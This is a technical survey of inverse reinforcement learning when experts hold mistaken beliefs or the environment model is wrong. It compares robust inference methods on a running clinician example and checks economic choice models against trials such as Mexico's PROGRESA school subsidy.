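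log π(a | s) + log p(s′ | s, a).

The first term is the log-probability of the expert's action, which depends on the reward and the expert's beliefs. The second is the log-probability of what happened next, which depends on the true dynamics.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated traveller crossing a landscape taken from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in forest, so the traveller had to choose between short cuts through the trees and longer, more reliable paths. A traveller who goes round the forest leaves few records of moving through it, but the detour is evidence that moves there often fail. By using this evidence, the method needed fewer demonstrations than two alternatives and estimated the dynamics more accurately. It also did better when the researchers transferred the reward and dynamics to a second landscape.

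In these tests, though, Herman and colleagues assumed that the traveller knew the true dynamics, so they never estimated a mistaken belief. That assumption also let them treat a detour as evidence about the forest. If the traveller had avoided an easy forest because he wrongly believed it was hard to cross, the learned model of the forest could have contained the same error.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

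*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) allows the expert's beliefs about the environment to be wrong and estimates them separately from the reward.

1. Record a person doing several tasks whose goals the analyst already knows.
2. Find the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable, assuming that the person follows the soft-optimal rule for those goals.
3. Keep these beliefs fixed and infer the reward from the person's behaviour on a new task.

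The first step needs several tasks because behavior on a single task is too easy to explain. If a person has only tried to reach one square, anything they do can be explained by supposing they believe every action leads straight to that square. Fewer explanations like this work when the same beliefs must also explain how the person tries to reach many other squares.

In one simulation, the user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with the wrong idea of what each button did, so pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the reward. When IRL used learned estimates of the user's beliefs instead, it recovered the reward accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together, as Herman and colleagues had proposed, beat random guessing but did much worse than estimating them separately. In another simulation, the user acted as if moving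 objects had no inertia, and the belief-learning method correctly identified this error.

The researchers then recruited 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, and each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. To estimate the players' beliefs, they drew 100 random versions of the game's physics and looked for the ones in which the key presses made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the players' actions fit a slower game better than the real one.

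To help players, software worked out where a key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired the thrusters to take it there in the real one. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, while the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

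This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower, and would benefit from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but lack the capacity to plan with them. The human study also did not test reward inference, which the team tried only on simulated users.

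### When the analyst assumes an accurate expert

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to estimating the reward and beliefs together, but let the analyst say in advance how accurate the beliefs probably are. Their method maximises the average over the records of

log π(a | s) + λ log p̂(s′ | s, a),

where p̂ is the expert's believed dynamics. The number λ sets the strength of the assumption that the expert is accurate. At λ = 0, the beliefs can be anything that helps to explain the choices. At a high λ, they must also predict what happened next in the records.

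Wei and colleagues found, surprisingly, that assuming a highly accurate expert made the learned policy more robust. When λ is high, the fit favours rewards and beliefs under which the expert's recorded behaviour scores well and the learner's own policy scores poorly. The beliefs must stay close to the records where records exist, so they become pessimistic about situations the records do not cover. A policy planned with these beliefs avoids unfamiliar situations, where it might otherwise exploit errors in the model. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard robot-control tasks, the method outperformed leading offline IRL methods without a separate penalty for unfamiliar situations.

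The finding is about policies and does not show that experts picture the environment accurately. The pessimistic parts of p̂ are also not necessarily what the expert believes. An expert may avoid a situation because they expect it to go badly, because they dislike it, or because they have never needed to go there. The method is based on the first explanation, which makes a robot cautious but could mislead someone studying doctors.

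### Beliefs and preferences in the same data

The clinician's choices reveal only the gap of 2 between treating and waiting, so a higher believed benefit can always offset a higher burden. Wei and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting, where a truly high reward and a falsely optimistic belief produce the same behaviour. Their λ reduces this ambiguity by assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an expert's behaviour is not enough to identify the expert's reward. They split an explanation into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes any false beliefs and biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program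 that produces it.

1. An explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. Some empty explanations add almost nothing to that program. In one, the person wants nothing and simply acts this way. In another, the person gets a point for each action they in fact take, and never thinks ahead.
3. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
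4. A realistic explanation also has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is probably longer.
5. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic explanation gives a person who wants the opposite and pursues it backwards. This is about as simple as the original and predicts the same behaviour.

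The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how much people's judgements of rationality vary. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. But the fifth step is hard to reject, and it doesn't require a bizarre planner. A clinician who wants patients to stay ill, and believes that the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 0.2, also prefers treatment, by a margin of (−10) × (−0.2) = 2.

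Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and think her hand will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. Matching the bet is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

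People can infer each other's goals and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Everyone who infers a reward from hospital records assumes that clinicians want patients to recover, which seems safe. Assuming that clinicians know how well each drug works is riskier, but easier to check.

### Evidence that separates them

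An analyst can infer the expert's beliefs from a task with a known reward, as Reddy and colleagues do. Suppose the clinician treats simulated patients in a training exercise that awards 10 points for a recovery and deducts nothing for treatment. A clinician who believes in a benefit of 0.2 treats 88% of them, and one who believes in 0.3 treats 95%. The analyst can then use the inferred belief to work out the burden on the real ward. This assumes that the clinician takes points as seriously as recoveries, chooses with the same degree of randomness, and has the same beliefs in both places.

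Economists who drop the assumption of correct beliefs have used the same approach. In the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) could estimate what professional servers believed because the reward was hardly in doubt (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it). They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs. Such restrictions are unavoidable because a full table of beliefs has far more entries than the expert's behaviour can determine.

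Watching the expert in several environments helps less when the expert's beliefs are wrong, because each new drug adds an unknown belief as well as an equation. The analyst makes progress only if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the clinician underestimates every drug's benefit by a third and treats 66% of patients with the weaker drug, whose true benefit is 0.1. If the analyst uses the true benefits, the two treatment rates correctly imply a burden of 0, and they imply that recovery is worth 6.7. But the analyst can't tell whether the clinician values recovery at 10 and underestimates the drugs, or values it at 6.7 and judges them correctly.

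Asking the expert may be easier. A clinician who says that 60 in 100 patients recover with the drug and 40 in 100 without it has supplied the missing 0.2. But people do not always act on the numbers they give, and an analyst working from old records may have nobody to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and their answers about beliefs may be no more stable.

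*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the experts' mistakes instead of explaining them. The analyst states how far each expert might fall short of the best possible total, and keeps every reward consistent with those limits. If the clinician's choices lose at most 0.4 per patient, the burden could be anything from about −0.3 to 3.5. That range includes the true value of 0, but it is too wide to settle many decisions. Kim and colleagues prove that further experts can narrow the range, even if none is close to optimal. However, a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

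### Wrong models of how people choose

False beliefs are one of many ways people depart from the soft-optimal rule. People may also be impatient or misjudge risks. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of human choice gives a nearly correct reward.

In the worst case, a model of a person's behavior can be almost exactly right and still lead to an inferred reward that is very far from the person's true one. Hong and colleagues show this for any set of records with continuous actions, such as steering angles, by constructing a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the records. If the records contain an angle of 12.31 degrees, for example, this person favors 12.31 but not 12.30. No known human bias works like this, and Hong and colleagues do not expect to see it in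 practice.

Their more useful result covers people whose choices respond smoothly to their reward:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's when both have the true reward. The number k describes how sharply the choice probabilities respond to a change in the reward where they respond least. The condition behind the bound fails if an action can become less attractive and then more attractive again as the reward for something rises, which happens in some simple navigation problems.

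For the mistaken clinician, the bound's usefulness depends on which burdens the analyst considers possible. With no burden, this clinician treats 88% of patients, while a model that assumes correct beliefs predicts 95%, so D is about 0.041. If the analyst knows that the burden is between 0 and 5, k is about 0.045 and the squared error is at most 1.8, so the inferred burden could be wrong by up to about 1.3. The actual error is 1. If the burden could be as low as −4, the model includes clinicians who treat nearly everyone and barely respond to a change in the burden. The bound then rises to about 90, which is more than the largest squared error possible in that range.

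Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in small grids and *Lunar Lander*, using both simulated biases and recordings of real people. Small errors in the model of human choice did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This supports efforts to improve such models, although the theory assumes a single best-fitting reward, which Skalse and Abate criticised.

### Options the expert never considered

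An analyst can also be wrong about which options the expert was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

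In simulations of such errors on four grids containing lava and a goal, the median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot usually chose an equally good route anyway. Losses were much larger when only the robot thought the best option was available and the person also had options that the robot had left out. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible under their true reward, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

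In a further experiment, the simulated person made a more natural mistake. They took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so they considered only routes that ended there and chose a long one that crossed some lava. The robot assumed they had also considered and rejected stopping elsewhere, which would have avoided the lava. The reward it inferred led to a route that lost 0.67, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2.

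Some of these errors are easy to notice, such as when the expert does something the analyst thought impossible. There is no such sign when the analyst lists an option the expert never had. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy runs out of the drug for 7.5% of patients and the records do not mention it. A clinician who feels no burden and knows the drug's true benefit treats 95% of the patients for whom the drug is available, or 88% of all patients. The table compares this clinician with two others who have the same treatment rate.

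| Clinician | Treats now | After a trial publishes the true benefit | After the pharmacy guarantees supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the benefit, burden of 1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Believes the benefit is 0.2, no burden | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Knows the benefit, no burden, drug sometimes out of stock | 88% | 88% | 95% |

If a hospital published such a trial or repaired its supply during the period its records cover, it may already have the evidence to tell these clinicians apart. The analyst would need to know the date of the change and compare the clinicians' choices before and after it.

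## Which inference methods allow for an uncertain model?

A planner picks the action with the highest calculated value, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. Suppose ten drugs are equally good and each estimated benefit has a standard error of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one, which the planner acts on, will typically be about 0.15 too high.

The problem is worse for actions that the records do not cover. Suppose the clinician in the running example could also give a double dose. Patients recover with probability 0.4 without the drug and 0.7 with one dose, so a model that extrapolates linearly predicts that everyone recovers with two. But a double dose is toxic, and only one patient in ten recovers. At a burden of 1 per dose, the clinician values no dose at 4, one dose at 6 and two doses at −1. The soft-optimal rule then gives fewer than one patient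 in a thousand a double dose, so 100 records will probably contain none. A planner with the right burden and the faulty model calculates a value of 10 − 2 = 8 for the double dose and recommends it for everyone.

Inference inherits this error because it uses the faulty model to plan for every candidate reward. Under that model, the clinician appears to keep turning down the best available treatment, so inference adjusts the reward to fit those choices. If the reward has one burden per dose, the best fit to 88 single doses and 12 untreated patients is a burden of about 3.2 instead of 1. Someone who later corrected the model but kept this reward would calculate that even a single dose is slightly worse than waiting. If the reward has a separate number for double doses, the fit is nearly perfect, but the clinician appears to strongly dislike double doses. This apparent dislike is a correction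 that belongs in the model, like Google's correction for the Nottingham gate.

### Penalising what the records do not cover

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the learned model but discourages the policy from going where that model is uncertain. The method uses demonstrations from the expert and transitions that can come from anyone.

1. Train several neural networks on the transitions to predict the next state and how widely it might vary.
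2. Give each action in each state a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. One option is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
3. Improve a policy slightly inside the model, where it earns the current trial reward minus the penalty.
4. Compare an expert's recorded trajectory with one that the policy produces in the model. Raise the reward for what the expert did more of, and lower it for what the policy did more of.
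5. Return to step 3. Taking small steps avoids solving the whole decision problem for each trial reward, as Rust's method does.

In the clinic, a penalty of 10 on the unrecorded double dose brings the inferred burden back to almost exactly 1. A penalty of 2 is too small and leaves it at about 2.3.

The penalty can also distort the inferred reward, because the method models the expert as incurring the penalty too. An experienced clinician may know a drug well even when the analyst has few records of it. If those sparse records lead to a penalty of 0.5 on the ordinary dose, the inferred burden falls to 0.5 to compensate.

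Penalties of this kind respond to sparse or noisy records but may miss misleading ones. If the records omit how sick patients looked, training on a million of them will lead the networks to make wrong predictions with high confidence.

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm maximises an approximation to the likelihood. They prove that the gap between the two is at most

β C / (1 − β) × the average of Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)|,

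where C limits the size of the state values and the average covers only the states and actions that the expert visits. The model can therefore be wrong elsewhere without spoiling the guarantee. This is less generous than it sounds, since a soft-optimal expert takes every action sometimes. The clinician's visits include the double dose, and collecting ten examples of it would take about 12,500 patients unless the transitions came from another source, such as a trial. The number of records required also rises more than 25-fold when the discount factor goes from 0.95 to 0.99.

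The guarantee concerns how well the reward explains the expert's choices, so it does not distinguish between rewards that explain them equally well. It also applies to the algorithm's final answer only when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If the reward is a neural network, the algorithm may return one that is only locally optimal.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots from MuJoCo. The table shows each learned policy's score as a percentage of the expert's. "Medium" transitions come from a half-trained policy, "replay" transitions from all of that policy's training, and "medium-expert" transitions from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour.

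| Robot | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% | 80% |
| HalfCheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| Walker2d | 74% | 74% | 78% | 43% |

The expert demonstrations were the same throughout, so the differences between the first three columns come from the transitions. The transition records that best covered the expert's behaviour gave the best results. The method outperformed all three other methods in six of the nine comparisons. The exceptions were all on Hopper, where it came last with medium transitions, behind cloning.

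The researchers also used the reward learned with medium-expert transitions to score the replay transitions, then trained a new policy on the scored data. This policy did about as well as one trained with a newly inferred reward. This shows that the reward works with different records of the same robot, but the robot's dynamics had not changed.

### Pessimism about values, without a world model

A learned world model takes a lot of computation and can make training unstable. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses no such model and applies pessimism directly to the long-run values, Q.

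1. Using the current trial reward, fit Q to the soft Bellman equation, with each recorded next state standing in for the model's prediction.
2. While fitting, add a penalty proportional to log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a), where a is the recorded action and the sum covers all actions. This pushes down the values of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones.
3. Move the reward towards Q(s, a) − β log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)), which is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward.
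4. Repeat until the reward and the values stop changing.

Under the soft-optimal rule, the penalty in step 2 is −log π(a | s), the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises. The method therefore combines behaviour cloning with a requirement that the values be consistent over time. This is why an unrecorded double dose gets a low value. If the records include poor decisions by non-experts, the penalty favours those too.

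Park set out to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. But once Q is fixed, changing the reward doesn't affect that likelihood, so Park uses Step 3 instead to decide how to change the reward.

The proof that the procedure converges to a single reward assumes that each round brings any two trial rewards closer together. This assumption fails for potential shaping when transitions are deterministic. If two trial rewards differ only by shaping, the values in step 1 offset the difference, the penalty in step 2 is unchanged, and step 3 returns two rewards exactly as far apart as before. If the reward is flexible enough to represent shaping, the result therefore depends partly on the reward the search started from.

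Park tested the method on four simulated MuJoCo robots. With one demonstration, it beat cloning and two other imitation methods on three of the robots. With ten, it matched or beat those methods on all four. Although the inference was offline, Park then trained a policy on the inferred reward by trial and error in the simulator, where a planner has no model errors to exploit. Park criticises Zeng and colleagues' method as complex and hard to scale, but did not include it in the comparison.

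### Inferring a reward without transition probabilities

Step 3 of Park's method relies on a single recorded next state, which is a poor guide when outcomes are uncertain. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) instead learn the average value of the next state. This is one number for each state and action, which is much easier to estimate than the probability of every possible next state.

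1. Choose an "anchor" action in each state whose reward is already known.
2. Fit Q so that the soft-optimal rule reproduces the recorded choices. This determines the differences between actions.
3. In the records where the expert took the anchor action, also require Q to satisfy the soft Bellman equation with the known reward. This determines the level of Q.
4. Train a second network, ζ(s, a), to predict the average value of the next state.
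5. Alternate between improving the two networks, then calculate the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β ζ(s, a).

The second network also corrects a bias in step 3. Suppose a recovery is worth 10 and treated patients recover 70% of the time, so the correct average is 7. Each record has a value of either 10 or 0, which differs from the average by 3 or −7. These differences average zero, but their squares average 21. An ordinary squared-error fit can reduce that 21 only by assigning recovery and illness values that are closer together than the true ones. Kang's lecture note explains that a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the target, but squaring the error adds the variance of the outcomes. The method estimates this variance with ζ and subtracts it.

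The analyst still needs recorded next states, examples of every action in the states the expert visits, and the true reward for one action in every state. If the analyst chooses these rewards arbitrarily, the inferred reward function fits the behaviour, but this is the normalisation that failed when the hospital changed drugs. The expert must also follow the soft-optimal rule and hold beliefs that match the actual probabilities.

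An analyst can avoid estimating transition probabilities as long as the dynamics stay the same. If the hospital adds a fee for each treatment, the analyst can subtract the fee from the inferred reward and plan from the same records. Kang and colleagues say that if the hospital introduces a new drug, the analyst must estimate the transition probabilities and model the change.

The new method's main test was a simulated version of Rust's bus problem with a known true reward. With records of 1,000 buses over 100 periods, the inferred rewards were wrong by 0.52% on average. Rust's own method was wrong by 0.71%, even though it had the exact transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward. With 100 irrelevant variables added to each bus's record, the new method's error rose to about 11%. Filling in a table of transition probabilities for that many variables would be impossible.

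These averages weight each mileage by how often it appears in the data, and most engines were nearly new. The table shows the estimated reward for keeping an engine at several mileages, in the simulation's own units.

| Mileage | Times recorded | True reward | New method | Rust's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.97 | −5.06 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.63 | −8.09 |
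| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.36 | −10.12 |

At high mileages, where there are few or no records, the new method underestimates the cost of running an old engine. A planner would exploit this kind of error. If replacement became more expensive, the company would keep its engines longer, and the prediction would rely on the least accurate part of the reward. Rust's method does better there because it uses the right formula, which analysts of real data cannot count on knowing.

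### Planning against an opponent

Sometimes the analyst knows the environment where the reward will be used but has only a rough idea of the one where the expert worked. Viano and colleagues bounded the damage from this mismatch and proposed an algorithm to reduce that damage. The algorithm allows for every environment that follows the learner's dynamics with probability α and does anything with probability 1 − α.

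Searching all these environments would be hard, so the algorithm uses an opponent instead. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst available action.

1. Start with a trial reward for each state.
2. Find the learner's best policy and the opponent's most damaging one, given each other.
3. Calculate how often the two together visit each state.
4. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often than the pair did, and lower the reward of the others.
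5. Repeat until the visits match, then discard the opponent and keep the learner's policy.

This method attributes the expert's accidents to the opponent. In the earlier example, the expert landed in a bad state 1% of the time by chance, and the standard method made the learner go there deliberately. If the opponent has control 1% of the time, its actions explain those visits, and the learner can always choose the good action. Viano and colleagues prove that the loss in this example falls to zero.

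The general guarantee for the robust algorithm is looser than the one for the standard method because it adds a term for the opponent's strength. The opponent can only use actions that exist in the learner's environment, so the dynamics it produces may be milder than the worst in the set. Both guarantees cover only rewards that depend on the state.

The analyst has to choose the opponent's strength. Viano and colleagues recommend half the estimated mismatch between the two environments, measured by their distance d. If the opponent is too weak, performance falls as the mismatch grows, much as it does with the standard method, while too strong an opponent makes the learner a little too cautious. In the simulated grids, the robust algorithm did better than the standard method when the mismatch was large, but sometimes slightly worse when it was small. The main graphs show results for the best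 of four strengths in each environment, which an analyst could not have identified in advance.

### Robust copying in changed conditions

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, May 2026) presents a way to prepare for changes that come after the demonstrations, such as a robot's joints wearing out. The method starts with a behaviour foundation model, a network trained on varied recordings from one environment without any particular task. A short list of numbers, z, then specifies which task the network should perform. In principle z is a compressed reward, but nobody can read it as a list of preferences.

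The standard method chooses z to minimise the average difference between the network's actions and the expert's. The robust version gives extra weight to the states where the network copies the expert worst, in case a change in dynamics makes those states more common. For example, suppose the difference is 1 in nine equally common states and 5 in a tenth, for an average of 1.4. If a change in dynamics could move a fifth of all visits from the other nine states to the tenth, the worst-case average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. The robust version minimises this worst-case average.

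The share of visits that can shift grows quickly with the horizon. If a change shifts up to one percentage point of each transition's probability, it can shift up to β × 0.01 / (1 − β) of the visits, where β is the discount factor. That is 19% at β = 0.95 and 99% at β = 0.99. At 99%, the method allows for almost any mix of states. A slower version is less pessimistic because it allows only mixes that the expert's policy could produce under some dynamics.

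Both versions were tested on simulated walking robots with altered gravity, body mass, friction and motor strength. Both generally lost less performance than the standard method as the changes grew, and the slower version usually did best. It took about ten minutes per task, compared with over five hours for earlier robust methods that train from scratch. The "expert" was itself a behaviour foundation model, which is probably easier for such a model to copy than a person would be.

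This method assumes the expert would keep the same policy after the change. That may be reasonable for a robot with a stiff joint, but not for a clinician whose drug becomes weaker.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An analyst can keep all the plausible rewards instead of choosing one, and check whether the same decision is best under each. Suppose we know only that the original drug's benefit is between 0.2 and 0.4, so that the burden, as before, could be anywhere from 0 to 2. If a new drug has a known benefit of 0.25, treating is better than waiting by 0.5 to 2.5. Treatment is therefore the better choice under every reward in the set, and a planner can choose it without knowing the burden.

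If the new drug's benefit is 0.15, the advantage of treating could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so treating is better under some of the inferred rewards and waiting is better under others. A cautious planner who compares worst cases would treat, because treating loses at most 0.5 per patient and waiting loses at most 1.5. The recommendation changes when the burden reaches 1.5, which corresponds to a benefit of 0.35 for the original drug. A trial that puts that benefit clearly below 0.35 would settle the decision, even if it left the exact burden uncertain.

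The set in this example allows for an error in the environment model, whereas Kim and colleagues take the dynamics as given and construct sets that allow for imperfect experts. To cover both, an analyst would have to build a set for each plausible model and combine the sets, which could leave a very wide range.

Kim and colleagues' sets of rewards always include one that is equal everywhere, under which all behaviours are equally good. They therefore choose the reward that gives the largest gap between the demonstrators' average total reward and that of a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. This gives a planner a single reward to maximise, but it discards the information about which decisions the data don't determine.

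One test of the selected reward used a grid with 20 hidden short cuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The measure was how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest possible total under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For maximum entropy IRL it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent behaviour as desirable even when every demonstrator makes the same kind of mistake. In a second test, five demonstrators could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. A small language model trained on their answers preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time.

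### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the analyst must know or have | Error it covers | What it sacrifices | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised world model (Zeng and colleagues) | Transitions that cover the expert's states and actions | Model errors where records are sparse | Good options that nobody recorded | Simulated robots, policy's score |
| Pessimistic values (Park) | Recorded next states | Inflated values for unrecorded actions | A model to plan with in new conditions | Simulated robots, policy's score |
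| No transition probabilities (Kang and colleagues) | Next states, every action, and one known reward per state | Errors from fitting transition probabilities | Predictions under new dynamics, unless the analyst adds a model | Simulated buses, accuracy of the reward |
| Opponent (Viano and colleagues) | The learner's dynamics and the rough size of the mismatch | Differences between the expert's environment and the learner's | Some performance when the mismatch is small, and rewards for actions | Simulated grids, policy's score |
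| Robust copying (Agrawal and colleagues) | Varied recordings and the rough size of future changes | Changes in dynamics after the demonstrations | A readable reward and some performance in normal conditions | Simulated robots, policy's score |
| Set of rewards (Kim and colleagues) | The dynamics and a limit on each expert's mistakes | Imperfect experts and ambiguous behaviour | A single answer, unless the analyst picks one | Simulated grid and language-model exercise, quality of the reward |

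None of these tests used a real control system, and four of the six methods were judged only by how well a policy performed. That is the right test for someone who wants a robot to walk, but it is little evidence of whether the reward is accurate. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the popular method IQ-Learn matched the expert's score at balancing a pole after a single demonstration, but on the simulated buses its inferred rewards were wrong by more than 110% on average.

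The two tests that examined the reward had favourable conditions. The simulated bus records left out nothing that mattered, and the moves in the grid were deterministic. Viano et al. and Agrawal et al. studied changed or mismatched dynamics but measured only the policy's score. These experiments therefore do not show how accurately any of the six methods recovers a reward when the environment model is badly wrong.

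## How can an inferred reward be tested before it guides decisions?

In a simulation, researchers know the expert's true reward and can compare the inferred one with it. With real experts they can't, so they usually hide some of the recorded decisions, infer the reward from the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones.

In the clinic, this test would miss the error that matters, which is a wrong reward inferred from a wrong estimate of the drug's benefit. Models that put the benefit at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 lead to three different rewards but the same predicted treatment rate, so they would score equally well even on a million held-out patients. The logarithm of the clinician's policy would score just as well, because it fits any behaviour when used as a reward. The test does catch a reward that overfits the training records or is too simple to fit them, so it is worth running first,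 with a cloned policy for comparison.

Analysts can make a holdout test harder by withholding the records that differ most from the rest. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a survey of economic models tested against trials and policy changes, describes one such test. Keane and Wolpin modelled American women's decisions about work and welfare without using data from Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower than in the other states. The model's forecasts for Texas were still plausible.

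### Predicting behaviour after a change

The clinic's three rewards predict different treatment rates once the hospital switches drugs. For the drug with a benefit of 0.15, the predicted rates are 82%, 62% and 38%, so records of about 50 patients would usually be enough to tell the rewards apart.

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006). It uses PROGRESA, a programme Mexico launched in 1997 that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments began in autumn 1998 and came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

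The researchers fitted their model to families who had received no subsidy, either because they lived in control villages or because payments had not yet begun. School was free, so these records contained no variation in its price. But a child at school can't earn a wage, and wages varied. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the working-paper version of the study, explain the idea with a one-child family that chooses school if

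value of school to the family + random term ≥ child's wage − subsidy.

A subsidy of 1,000 pesos has the same effect on this choice as a wage that is 1,000 pesos lower. The response to wages therefore predicts the response to a subsidy that no family in the data has received.

The full model covers 3,311 landless households. Each year, a couple decides whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. The parents' reward depends on household consumption, the number of children, their schooling and their time at home, with a penalty for distant secondary schools. The model also allows for three hidden types of family with different preferences.

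The table compares the predictions with the trial results for children aged 12 to 15, the group in which the subsidy had most of its effect.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, measured | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Effect, subsidised against control villages | 7.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Effect, subsidised villages before and after | 11.5 points | 6.8 points |
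| Effect, difference between the two groups' changes | 10.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Effect predicted for the subsidised villages | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The attendance predictions are within a point of the truth, but the predicted effect is too large for boys, though about right for girls. The prediction for boys was still close because the model underestimated their attendance without the subsidy, which partly cancelled the exaggerated effect. It predicted that 68.8% of boys in the control villages would attend in 1998, when 72.5% did. For girls in those villages, it predicted 61.8%, against an actual 66.5%. The predicted effects in the table are the model's predicted attendance minus actual attendance in 1997. If both figures come from the model, the effects rise to 11.2 points for girls and 11.3 for boys.

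The trial was also too small to be a demanding test. With about 200 children of each sex in each group, a rough 95% interval for the comparison between villages runs from −1 to 17 points for girls and from −5 to 12 for boys. The true intervals are probably wider because children in the same village resemble each other. The boys' result could be partly chance. In the full sample, which includes families with land, the measured effect on boys was larger and similar to that on girls. The model did worse for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but fallen behind, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

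The trial changed what families were paid but left the dynamics largely unchanged. Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that predictions about the effect of adding a known amount to a reward don't depend on the analyst's normalisation. The result therefore supports the model's estimate of how families weigh money against schooling. It provides little evidence about the parts of the reward that choices don't determine, which matter when the dynamics change.

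After the comparison, Todd and Wolpin used the model to look for a better scheme. Moving the payments for grades 3 to 5 to later grades, at about the same total cost, raised the predicted gain in schooling from 0.54 years to 0.68 for girls and 0.65 for boys. The trial gives this prediction some support because both involve the same kind of payment. It gives less support to their predictions about a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade, which depend on how much parents value money they will receive years later.

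### Later trials

Later comparisons have had mixed results. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan fitted a model to teachers in India whose pay depended on attendance, and it accurately predicted the attendance of teachers on flat pay. In Canada, a job-search model matched the effect of an earnings supplement on moves from welfare to work in British Columbia, but predicted too many such moves in New Brunswick.

A model that closely fits observed behavior can still fail to predict how people will respond to a new policy. In a 2018 study by Choi, several models closely matched the work and welfare decisions of the control group in a Minnesota trial. The trial let the treatment group keep more of their benefits when they worked, and their hours fell substantially. The models had predicted a small fall or even a rise, and their predictions also failed in Vermont.

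A study in Mozambique tested a change in beliefs instead of payments. Miller, de Paula and Valente modelled women's contraceptive choices using their estimates of the risk of pregnancy, which were generally too low. The model predicted that correct information would raise intended use by 4.8 percentage points among women who had underestimated the risk, and the measured rise was 4.4 points. This is evidence that researchers can ask about beliefs and predict the effect of correcting them, although intentions may not match later behaviour.

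Holding out one arm of a trial to test a model leaves less data for estimating it. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* describes the practice as intuitively appealing but not well grounded. Todd and Wolpin defend it, arguing that researchers often revise a model until it fits and that holding out data limits the benefit of doing so. Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the experimental variation for estimation and the rest for testing.

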